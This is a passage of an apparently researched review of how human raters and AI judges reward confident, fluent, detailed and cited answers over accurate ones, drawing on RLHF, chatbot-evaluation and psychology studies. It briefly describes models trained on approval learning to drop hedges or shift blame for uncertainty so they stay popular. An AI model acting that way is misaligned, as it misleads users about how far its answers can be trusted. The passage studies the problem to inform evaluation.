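Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after training on human feedback (RLHF). In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and a version trained on human-written demonstrations both used more hedges than strengtheners. The version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than hedges. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions.

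The prompts may explain this reversal, which seems to conflict with the preference data, where strengtheners brought no advantage. Many of the prompts told the models to state how certain they were, so a model that had learned to avoid doubt could follow the instruction only by using strengtheners. When asked ordinary questions, the nine chat models in the study used a phrase of certainty or doubt in at most 5% of answers, as one would expect if training penalised doubt without rewarding certainty. However, OpenAssistant's reward model was trained on the preference data, while the reversal appeared in models from OpenAI and Meta. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

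### Better decisions from a less popular system

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, found that hedges can be useful to readers even when they are unpopular, so a penalty for doubt could do harm. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers presented as coming from an AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong.

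One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. For another, a random half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was the same for all three groups.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
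| Participants' answers correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about 9 points, mostly by making them less likely to accept wrong answers. The hedges also made people less keen to use the system, so ranking the three versions by how much people wanted to use them would put the most helpful one last.

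Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" did not make participants less willing to use the system, and their effect on accuracy was too small to be statistically significant. Participants' explanations suggest why this wording worked differently from "I'm not sure". About 21% of those who saw "I'm not sure" attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. A model trained on approval could therefore learn to attribute its uncertainty to the subject, which would keep it popular but give users a weaker warning.

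Still, it was reasonable for participants to want to use the search engine less, even if the hedges were its most useful feature. It hedged half its answers at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People who had no AI answers did best of all.

In experiments with 300 participants altogether, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) found that 69% of users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission that the model did not know. In another comparison, 61% preferred answers that left false statements unmarked to answers that marked them as false. The 69% probably reflects more than a dislike of doubt, since "I don't know" also leaves the question unanswered, while the falsehood seems to answer it for a user who cannot tell that it is false.

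People do not seem to object to uncertainty as a subject. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared human choices with those of three language models. All three models favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that stressed flexibility or "embracing uncertainty", while people leaned the other way. An answer can advise someone to live with uncertainty in plain, confident sentences, so human raters could still penalise hedged facts. The comparison also suggests that replacing human raters with models would not automatically raise the scores of answers that express doubt.

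### What the model could have told the reader

Leaving out a hedge deprives the reader of information only if something in the model indicated that its answer might be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches people. They recorded each model's confidence in its answer, then showed people the answer with an explanation and asked how likely it was to be right. The study had 301 participants and used answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

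A statistic called AUC measures how well each set of estimates separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the default explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, and tended to overestimate how accurate the models were. The models' confidence was a useful guide to their likely mistakes, but their ordinary prose conveyed very little of that information.

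When Steyvers and colleagues had language models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", people's confidence in the answers rose with each step. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording reflects its confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. In those ratings, people judged the answers' accuracy better.

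Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, and they agreed with it in 82% of responses. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants could search the web, and hedging raised accuracy. A hedge helps when the reader can act on it. Crowd raters who work quickly, without the time or pay to look things up, find the doubt uncomfortable and benefit little from it, which may be one reason they undervalue it.

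### When a hedge deserves a lower score

"I think Paris is the capital of France" is a worse answer than "Paris is the capital of France". Any capable model reliably gets this fact right, so the hedge understates the model's confidence and may lead the reader to check something that needs no checking. When the model has a real chance of being wrong, a hedge is warranted and leaving it out makes the answer worse. Raters are therefore right to mark down needless hedges, but show bias when they mark down warranted ones.

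Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of where the line falls. Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, a hedge on a right answer cut participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, a loss of 11.7 points. On a wrong answer it raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, a gain of 15.2 points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, a hedge improves accuracy on average when

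15.2 × (1 − *p*) > 11.7 × *p*

which holds when *p* is below about 0.57. On these figures, hedging an answer that is 90% likely to be right would cost people about 9 points of accuracy. The estimate is crude, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of eight questions and counts every mistake as equally bad. A doctor might want a warning about a 10% chance of missing a tumour. But it shows how a model could hedge far too much, and why a blanket rule that rewards every "perhaps" would make answers less useful.

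Raters who cannot check the facts have another reason to mark down doubt. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their certainty, 53% of the answers with strengtheners (words that express confidence) were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. If two rival answers are right at those rates, independently of each other, and exactly one of them is right, it will be the strengthened one about 71% of the time. A rater who always picked that answer would be using the best clue available, but training models on those choices teaches them to drop the hedges that provide the clue.

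How well a hedge indicates that an answer may be wrong depends on the model. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, tested five commercial models and found that their use of strengtheners and hedges ranged from matching correctness perfectly to being inversely related to it. Readers also interpret the same word differently. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. Human speakers also hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as politeness towards a superior or fear of blame. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected the search engine of similar motives, such as avoiding liability, which would give them little reason to credit it for hedging.

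It may help if an answer explains its doubt. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of people checking a model's medical answers, some participants complained that they did not understand how the system had determined its certainty. Others said they just trusted the AI. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes generic from explained doubt on a five-point scale for medical answers. A generic "please consult a doctor" scores 2. Naming the source of the doubt, for instance that nobody can exclude a condition without a chest X-ray, scores 3. To score 5, an answer must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, explain the important doubts, and suggest a next step where one would help.

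According to research that Ulmer and colleagues cite, confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility once they prove wrong, while speakers who hedged keep more of people's trust. A single rating would not capture this benefit of hedging. It is uncertain whether the finding applies to chatbots. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the type of confidence signal made no detectable difference once people knew whether the answer was right.

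Even a careful rater with a search engine would struggle to score hedges fairly one answer at a time. If the rater looks up "I think it's Venus" and finds it is correct, the hedge looks needless. Yet a model that is right in 60 of 100 such cases should hedge in all of them, including the 60 it gets right. Calibration, the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right, can be measured only across many answers. To reward it, a developer would have to group a model's answers by how sure they sound and count how many in each group are true.

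## Fluency, detail and citations as substitutes for accuracy

Raters who cannot check a claim can judge the answer by its fluency, its names and figures, and the web pages it cites, as well as by how confident it sounds. A language model can supply all of these as easily for a false claim as for a true one.

Fluency, the grammar, organisation and readability of an answer, often comes with an assertive tone, plenty of detail and a tidy layout, which makes it hard to tell which of them a rater liked. But each can change without the others. Suppose a model makes the Mercury mistake again and writes, "Mercury hottest planet, because it more close to Sun." None of these four revisions corrects it:

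- More fluent: "Mercury is the hottest planet because it is the closest to the Sun."
- More assertive: "Mercury hottest planet, no doubt at all, because it more close to Sun."
- More detailed: "Mercury hottest planet, 430 °C in day, because it only 58 million km from Sun."
- Better laid out: "Hottest planet: Mercury. Reason: it more close to Sun."

Tone, fluency and layout are purely presentation, since changing them leaves the factual claims the same. The detailed version adds a temperature and a distance, both correct, which a pupil might want. A citation also adds the claim that the cited page supports the sentence. A rater who prefers detailed or well-sourced answers may therefore be valuing useful content. The rater goes wrong when they take the extra figures as a sign that Mercury is the right planet, or give credit for a source that does not support the answer.

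### Well-written errors against badly written truths

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had raters compare fluent answers that contained factual errors with correct answers written in flawed English. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several versions. Some versions contained factual errors, while others were correct but imitated an English learner's spelling or grammar mistakes. Wu and Aji checked the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had not followed its instructions. Each version was written at about 100 words and again at about 50.

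Judges saw two answers to a question and picked the better one or declared a tie. A group of 377 crowd workers judged all 5,280 pairings, and 20 expert raters judged 200 of them. Raters counted as experts if they had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, but they had no special knowledge of the subjects. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also acted as judges. The table gives the scores for the 100-word answers on the chess-style scale that leaderboards use.

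| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

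Crowd workers gave fluent answers with several major errors about the same ratings as correct answers with bad grammar. The experts' scores imply that they would choose the correct answer about 78% of the time. The two model judges would choose the fluent, incorrect one a little over 60% of the time.

Wu and Aji summarise their result as a preference for answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones. The experts' scores fit that summary only for answers with a single minor error. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so small differences in score are unreliable, but the 216-point gap between answers with major errors and answers with bad grammar is probably not due to chance.

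The crowd's scores suggest indifference more than a preference for good prose. They imply that a correct, well-written answer would beat one with major errors only 59 times in 100 and one with bad grammar only 61 times in 100. Yet some of the major errors were absurd. An answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Raters could have doubted that advice without looking anything up, and the form made them wait 20 seconds before submitting. But some probably read very little, and careless choices pull all the scores towards the starting value of 1000.

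A second round of ratings helps explain why the errors lowered scores so little. Wu and Aji had judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and the crowd raters still gave nearly equal accuracy scores to short correct answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955). These raters seem to have missed the errors. If they had noticed them but let good writing outweigh them, their accuracy scores should have been clearly lower for the answers with errors.

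GPT-4, by contrast, could detect many of the errors, but bad grammar outweighed them in its single overall score. When it rated accuracy alone, it scored the ungrammatical answers at 1018 and those with major errors at 794, the reverse of its overall ranking. Separate ratings can therefore help, but they do little if the judge doesn't notice the errors.

GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch, so the answers differ in more than their errors. The major errors often turned good advice into bad, which should have lowered those answers' scores and so cannot explain the crowd's leniency. Raters may also reasonably mark down bad grammar, since it can make an answer hard to understand. Crowd workers scored correct 50-word answers at 970, below the 100-word answers with major errors, but this comparison is weaker evidence because a shorter answer also contains less information. The model judges were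 even instructed to consider the level of detail.

GPT-4 and Claude-1 are long out of date as judges, but more recent work finds related weaknesses. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of errors to long answers. Language models that gave an overall judgement tracked the errors less reliably than methods that split an answer into claims and checked each one. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) comes closer to testing style with the content held fixed. It presents the same scientific ideas in different styles and finds that style influences model judges' assessments.

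### Copying ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

Wu and Aji put the errors in deliberately, but a similar mismatch between style and accuracy can arise when developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, producing an "imitation model". In early 2023, several developers reported that their imitations of ChatGPT nearly matched the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training open models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had posted online.

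In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions taken from real Google searches. The table shows the scores of imitation models of two sizes, measured in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | Before imitation | After copying general conversations | After copying short factual answers |
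|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on ChatGPT's conversations made the models worse at this test, though it made them write much more like ChatGPT. On prompts where ChatGPT used a list, the original model used one 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitation model gave a completely wrong explanation in the same format as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary.

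Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fluent, confident and well-structured answers misled the raters, who lacked expertise and time. That is plausible, but the study did not hold content fixed, and its two main results come from different questions. Nobody counted the factual errors in the 255 pairs the raters saw. If many of those prompts needed little factual knowledge, the imitation models may have deserved their ratings. The 70% figure includes ties as well as wins, so undecided raters counted in the imitation models' favour.

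The benchmark gives credit only when an answer exactly matches a reference, so a model that has picked up a chatty style can lose points for a correct answer in the wrong form. This may account for some of the fall from 17 to 10, and for some of the gain after training on short answers. Format probably doesn't explain everything, because copying general conversations also failed to raise scores on the other two benchmarks, a broad multiple-choice exam and a programming test. The study provides good evidence that developers could copy ChatGPT's style far more easily than its knowledge, but only indirect evidence that raters rewarded the style instead of accuracy.

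### Detail and density

Fluency can sway a comparison only if one answer is more fluent than the other, and commercial systems soon became hard to tell apart. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people rate the fluency of four AI search engines from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged only from 4.40 to 4.59 (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). When all the answers read well, raters have to choose on other grounds, such as the amount of detail, which is easy to see.

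Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, report that evaluators tended to prefer dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or broken. The evaluators also confused criteria, for instance by treating a lack of depth as a lack of correctness. They judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the French chatbot LeChat in three rounds, with prompts that ranged from recent events to everyday problems and trick questions.

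Asked a trick question about an "AI & Democracy Summit" that never took place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible pages about topics such a summit might have covered. To another trick question, Gemini correctly answered that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. Oliveira and colleagues regard this list as misleading speculation, which none of the evaluators reported.

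The study had only three evaluators, all from the same research group as its two analysts and manager. A copying mistake prevented them from assessing citations in the first round, so the findings about references come from 13 prompts. The evaluators were also inconsistent, sometimes giving low marks to answers with good sources. Each chatbot wrote its own answer, so the content varied too. On a question about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat 386, and an evaluator who preferred Gemini's answer may have found more useful information in it or just been impressed by its length. The study is best read as a description of how careful, educated people can misjudge answers, not as an estimate of how often they do.

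Stronger evidence comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which varied the material accompanying an answer. Participants checked information that an AI system had extracted from documents, using the full source text, selected passages from it, or an explanation written by a language model. The explanations made checking faster but led participants to trust the system too much and notice fewer errors. The problem may be worse for complex answers, though the evidence for this is preliminary. An explanation seems to add reasons to believe an answer without giving the reader source text to compare it with.

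### Citations that few people open

Citations should be the most useful kind of detail, because they let a reader check an answer. The largest set of votes on them comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 on a branch of Chatbot Arena where the competing models could search the web. The study added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula to see which were associated with winning.

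Answers with more citations won more often. The coefficient was 0.209, so an increase of one unit on the study's standardised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page it cited. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27, so voters apparently gave almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

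These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, and the competing answers differed in content. Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations. A model that reads more pages may both cite more of them and write a better answer. The "irrelevant" label covers both invented connections and claims that depart only slightly from the source. A claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true, and the researchers did not measure whether the claims were true. The votes therefore show that people don't reliably reward accurate sourcing, not that they prefer false answers.

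Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning, yet the three best models were all reasoning models, so voters weren't simply counting links either. Answers that cited Wikipedia lost slightly more often, perhaps because its articles are too broad or out of date for some questions.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed participants AI answers collected from Google on nine subjects, including inflation and vaccines, and randomly assigned some people to see the same text with references. The whole experiment, which also tested other features, had 4,927 American participants. References raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it. Broken, invalid or made-up links raised both as much as valid links did.

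This is the best evidence that a citation can make an answer more credible without supporting it. But Li and Aral asked how much people trusted an answer, not which of two answers they preferred. The effect on trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects. The text was also the same with good and bad links, so the experiment did not test whether references keep readers from noticing errors in the answer.

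Few people may look at the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so the presence of a source seems to have mattered more than the number. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations.

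Some participants received random citations, taken from answers to other people's questions. Their trust was about 0.27 points lower than that of participants with valid citations, which Ding and colleagues interpret as a sign that citation quality matters. This is doubtful because participants moved the mouse over a citation in only about a tenth of the answers, and without doing so they could not tell that it was random. For those answers to produce the whole difference, trust in them would have had to fall by nearly 3 points. But answers whose random citations were checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, only about 0.6 below the overall average for cited answers. The 0.27-point difference may partly reflect chance differences between the groups, especially as the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from different people.

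Raters can also like answers that have few citations. In the 2023 comparison by Liu and colleagues, raters found YouChat's answers the most helpful and informative (4.62 out of 5), although its citations fully supported only 11% of its sentences. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest rating, 4.34. Across the four search engines, citation accuracy and perceived helpfulness were correlated at −0.96.

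That figure rests on only four points, and raters may have had a good reason for their preference. Liu and colleagues found that Bing Chat often copied closely from the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it reproduced material about biological evolution. Raters who found that answer unhelpful were right, even if its citations were accurate. Sourcing and helpfulness are separate qualities, and people's confidence in an answer may not track either one. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers and did not always place more trust in the objectively better one.

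Citations can improve people's judgement if the evidence is easy to see. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data analysis chatbot whose citations opened a small window showing the steps and results behind each claim. People with these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who received no explanation. Incorrect claims also seemed less accurate with the citations than with the underlying program code, probably because the window was easier to understand. Raters could compare a claim with its evidence on the same screen, without searching a web page for the relevant sentence.

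## Why confident and fluent statements are believed

Psychologists have studied for decades why people believe confident speakers and easily read sentences, mostly in studies that didn't involve AI. Four explanations could account for why a rater accepts a false answer that sounds sure or reads well. Several may apply to the same rater, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Why the rater accepts the answer | Prediction |
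|---|---|---|
| Confidence heuristic | A speaker who sounds sure probably knows | Words of certainty or doubt change belief even if the rest of the answer stays the same |
| Processing fluency | The sentence was easy to take in, and the rater mistakes this ease for a sign of truth | Anything that makes text easier to read raises belief, even its colour |
| Halo effect | One good quality improves the rater's impression of the others | Ratings of separate qualities rise and fall together |
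| Cost of checking | Looking the claim up takes time or money | Tone matters less when checking is cheap |

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that a speaker who sounds sure is knowledgeable. Thomas and McFadyen proposed it in 1995 as a mathematical model of people who have to decide something together. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate it with two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both, while Ben knows nothing about either. If Ava sounds surer, Ben does well to follow her, even if she never mentions her sister.

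The model assumes that people sound confident in proportion to what they know, and that speaker and listener want the same outcome. A used-car dealer who promises that a car will last five more years may know a lot about it, but the buyer has good reason to ignore the dealer's confident tone, because the dealer wants to make the sale.

Pulford and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of students, who earned the most money if both chose the right option. In the first experiment, 56 students tried to match a police-style composite picture to one of nine photographs. One partner had a good likeness and the other a poor one, and they could talk but not see each other's picture. The better-informed partner's choice prevailed in 61% of trials and the other's in 32%. In two later experiments with simple shapes, the better-informed partner prevailed in 86% and 85% of trials. Some students in the last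 experiment communicated only by text chat, which made no detectable difference, so the effect doesn't depend on tone of voice or eye contact.

A better-informed partner also has better reasons to give, so these results don't isolate the effect of confidence. They also point to another cue, which is speaking first. Partners who suggested an answer first tended to get their way, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Going first is a useful sign among people, since the better-informed partner did so in 73% of trials, but a chatbot answers at once whether or not it has good information.

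In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) varied advisers' confidence while keeping their knowledge the same. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. For example, if the first gives a stock a 70% chance and the second gives it 95%, both are predicting a rise and will be right or wrong together. A Wake Forest University press release on the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two thirds of the students would have hired the overconfident one. Students also tended to think that this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, to believe mistakenly that this adviser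 had made more correct predictions.

Later work confirms that people prefer confident advisers but gives reason to doubt that they dislike uncertainty itself. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Advisers who said they were "not sure" received lower ratings, but those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" did not. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked a "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. The finding on numerical probabilities is hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's earlier result, in which the less popular adviser also gave them. The audience may also matter, as *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* finds that reflective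 thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

Experiments on AI answers support this explanation more directly than the other three. Confidence signals in Warren and colleagues' study and first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' study both changed how much people believed an answer.

### When the heuristic works

Whether it is sensible to trust a confident tone depends on how the speaker uses it. Suppose that 70% of a speaker's claims are true, and that the speaker sounds sure when making 90% of the true claims and 45% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sure-sounding claim is true is

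(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.45) = 0.63 / 0.765 ≈ 0.82

Hearing the sure tone therefore raises the probability that a claim is true from 70% to about 82%. Not hearing it is even more informative, because the probability then falls to about 30%.

Now suppose that a second speaker is also right 70% of the time but sounds sure when making 90% of their true claims and 90% of their false ones. The probability that a confident claim is true is then 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27), or 0.70. This equals the speaker's overall accuracy, so the listener learns nothing from the confident tone about whether a claim is true.

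The benefit depends on how many times more often a speaker sounds sure when right than when wrong. The first speaker sounds sure twice as often when right, which doubles the odds that a claim is true from 7:3 to 14:3. Someone who sounded sure on only 10% of true claims and 5% of false ones would give the same boost, though less often. A speaker can therefore sound sure most of the time and still be informative, as long as they sound less sure often enough when the claim is false.

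Listeners learn roughly how reliable a confident tone is from dealing with other people, whose confidence usually reflects their knowledge to some extent. If they judge the second speaker by how often the first speaker's confident claims are true, they will give the second speaker's confident claims an 82% chance of being true when the real figure is 70%. They can't detect the mistake from a single answer, since both speakers may use the same words.

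A language model that states everything plainly sounds sure all the time, even if it never writes "certainly". In a study by Zhou and colleagues, participants trusted plain statements almost as much as statements strengthened with words like "certainly".

### Confident speakers who turn out to be wrong

Listeners could protect themselves by withdrawing trust from speakers who prove overconfident. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) found that people do this in some circumstances. They asked 444 people to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task that involved reading emotions in photographs of faces. Some participants read how well the candidates thought they had done in a practice round. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked about their backgrounds, one with an expansive posture and a firm voice, the other hunched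 and timid.

At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average in the practice round. After that, 60% of the readers chose the cautious candidate, who had predicted a poor score, but 67% of the viewers still chose the confident one. Results were similar in a repeat with 201 people, where 64% of readers chose the cautious candidate and 66% of viewers chose the confident one.

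Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to deniability. A written boast about a score can be proved false once the score is known, but nobody can prove that a firm voice meant "I did well". When the researchers clearly tied a candidate's confident manner to a claim that could be proved false, that manner did harm the candidate's reputation.

By analogy, a chatbot might lose more trust by saying "I'm certain it's Mercury" than by giving a brisk, orderly answer that names Mercury without mentioning certainty. However, Warren and colleagues detected no such difference between types of confidence signal.

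Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, also found that misplaced confidence lowered people's ratings of the speaker. Their 184 participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with help from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. After five wrong answers in a row, advisers who had claimed about 95% confidence received an average credibility rating of 2.2, compared with 2.8 for those who had claimed about 30%. But participants were not detectably less willing to follow the overconfident advisers when revising later guesses.

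Participants in both experiments learned how the speaker had performed. A rater who misses an error gets no such feedback and keeps trusting a confident tone.

### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easily a reader takes in a statement. It describes the reader's experience rather than the text, and it can come from clear print as well as good grammar. One explanation for why people believe fluent statements is that they mistake this ease for familiarity, and they tend to believe familiar claims.

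In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen and changed only the colour of the text. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in paler colours such as yellow. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance, and the clear ones significantly more often than chance.

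The effect was small, and attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at 0.13 standard deviations. Other studies in their review found anything from no overall effect of legibility to effects of more than one standard deviation, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the set-up. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect of colour contrast in two online studies. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the text was easier to process, but they did not believe those statements more. After combining their data with earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

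Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, has a more reliable effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for signs that small studies with weak results were missing. This may be because repeated statements are easier to process, but according to a rival theory, repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, so that it fits better with the rest of what a person remembers. The repetition effect is therefore not clear evidence that processing fluency makes statements seem true, even though it is the most reliable finding in this field.

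People can also learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. In an experiment by Unkelbach that Silva and colleagues describe, participants judged whether easy statements were true and received feedback. Every true statement was in faint colours and every false one in strong colours. Participants then judged statements they could not verify, and they believed the faint ones more. Ease apparently works like a confident tone, as a cue whose value people learn from experience. It can also be a good cue. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that believing repeated statements more makes people's beliefs more accurate if the source usually tells the truth.

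Applying this research to chatbots is an analogy, because faint colours and repetition are not much like a well-organised paragraph. The closest evidence concerns wording. Silva and colleagues cite a finding that statements seem truer when they rhyme. Other research had found the same for concrete wording, which resembles the detail in a polished answer, but Henderson tried to replicate that result in two thesis experiments and found no effect of meaningful size. Processing fluency could explain why Wu and Aji's crowd workers gave lenient scores to fluent answers with errors, but there are other possible explanations.

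### One good quality and the rest

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character agreed too closely. A good impression of one quality had apparently spread to the others. But a careful writer may well produce answers that are both clear and accurate, so agreement between ratings does not prove a halo effect. A proper test changes one quality and has raters judge another that has stayed the same.

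Hosking and colleagues came close to testing whether raters' impression of one quality affects their judgment of another. Raters marked more factual errors in a model's answer when it was paired with a different question. Their impression of the answer's relevance affected their judgment of its accuracy, but it is an inference that fluency or tone would have the same effect.

The confidence heuristic leads readers to believe an answer because it sounds sure. The halo effect can also work in the other direction, making an answer sound surer because the reader already believes it. This could explain why Denecke and Gabarron's participants perceived more confidence in accurate medical replies, though the replies also differed in content.

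If halo effects are common, asking raters for a separate accuracy score won't solve the problem, because an answer's other qualities will affect that score too.

### The cost of checking

Raters may also know that tone is a poor guide to accuracy but rely on it because checking takes too much effort. In a second experiment, Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could check an adviser's accuracy. They gave 377 people five photographs and an adviser who was either always right or always wrong. Participants either learned the adviser's accuracy for free, could not learn it, or could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph, half the most they could earn on each photograph.

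Without feedback, participants moved their guesses 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards an unsure adviser's. With free feedback, advisers who were confident and wrong received the lowest credibility ratings.

When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of people with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of people with a confident one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to get feedback that could have shown it was unjustified. People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% towards unsure ones, while those who bought it moved about two thirds of the way towards both. However, people chose whether to buy feedback, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

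Declining to pay was often reasonable. Feedback arrived only after the participant's final guess, so it could help only with later photographs. A rater faces a similar calculation. If *p* is the probability that a claim is false, *v* is what the rater gains by catching an error and *c* is the cost of a search, checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *v* > *c*

Suppose a rater gains 50p by catching an error and spends 15p worth of time on each search. The rater should then check any claim with more than a 30% chance of being false. For the first speaker in the probability example, the rater should check the claims that don't sound sure, about 70% of which are false, and accept the sure ones, 18% of which are false. Out of 1,000 claims, the rater would miss 135 of the 300 false ones. With the same policy, the rater would miss twice as many, 270, from the second speaker, who sounds equally sure when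 right and wrong.

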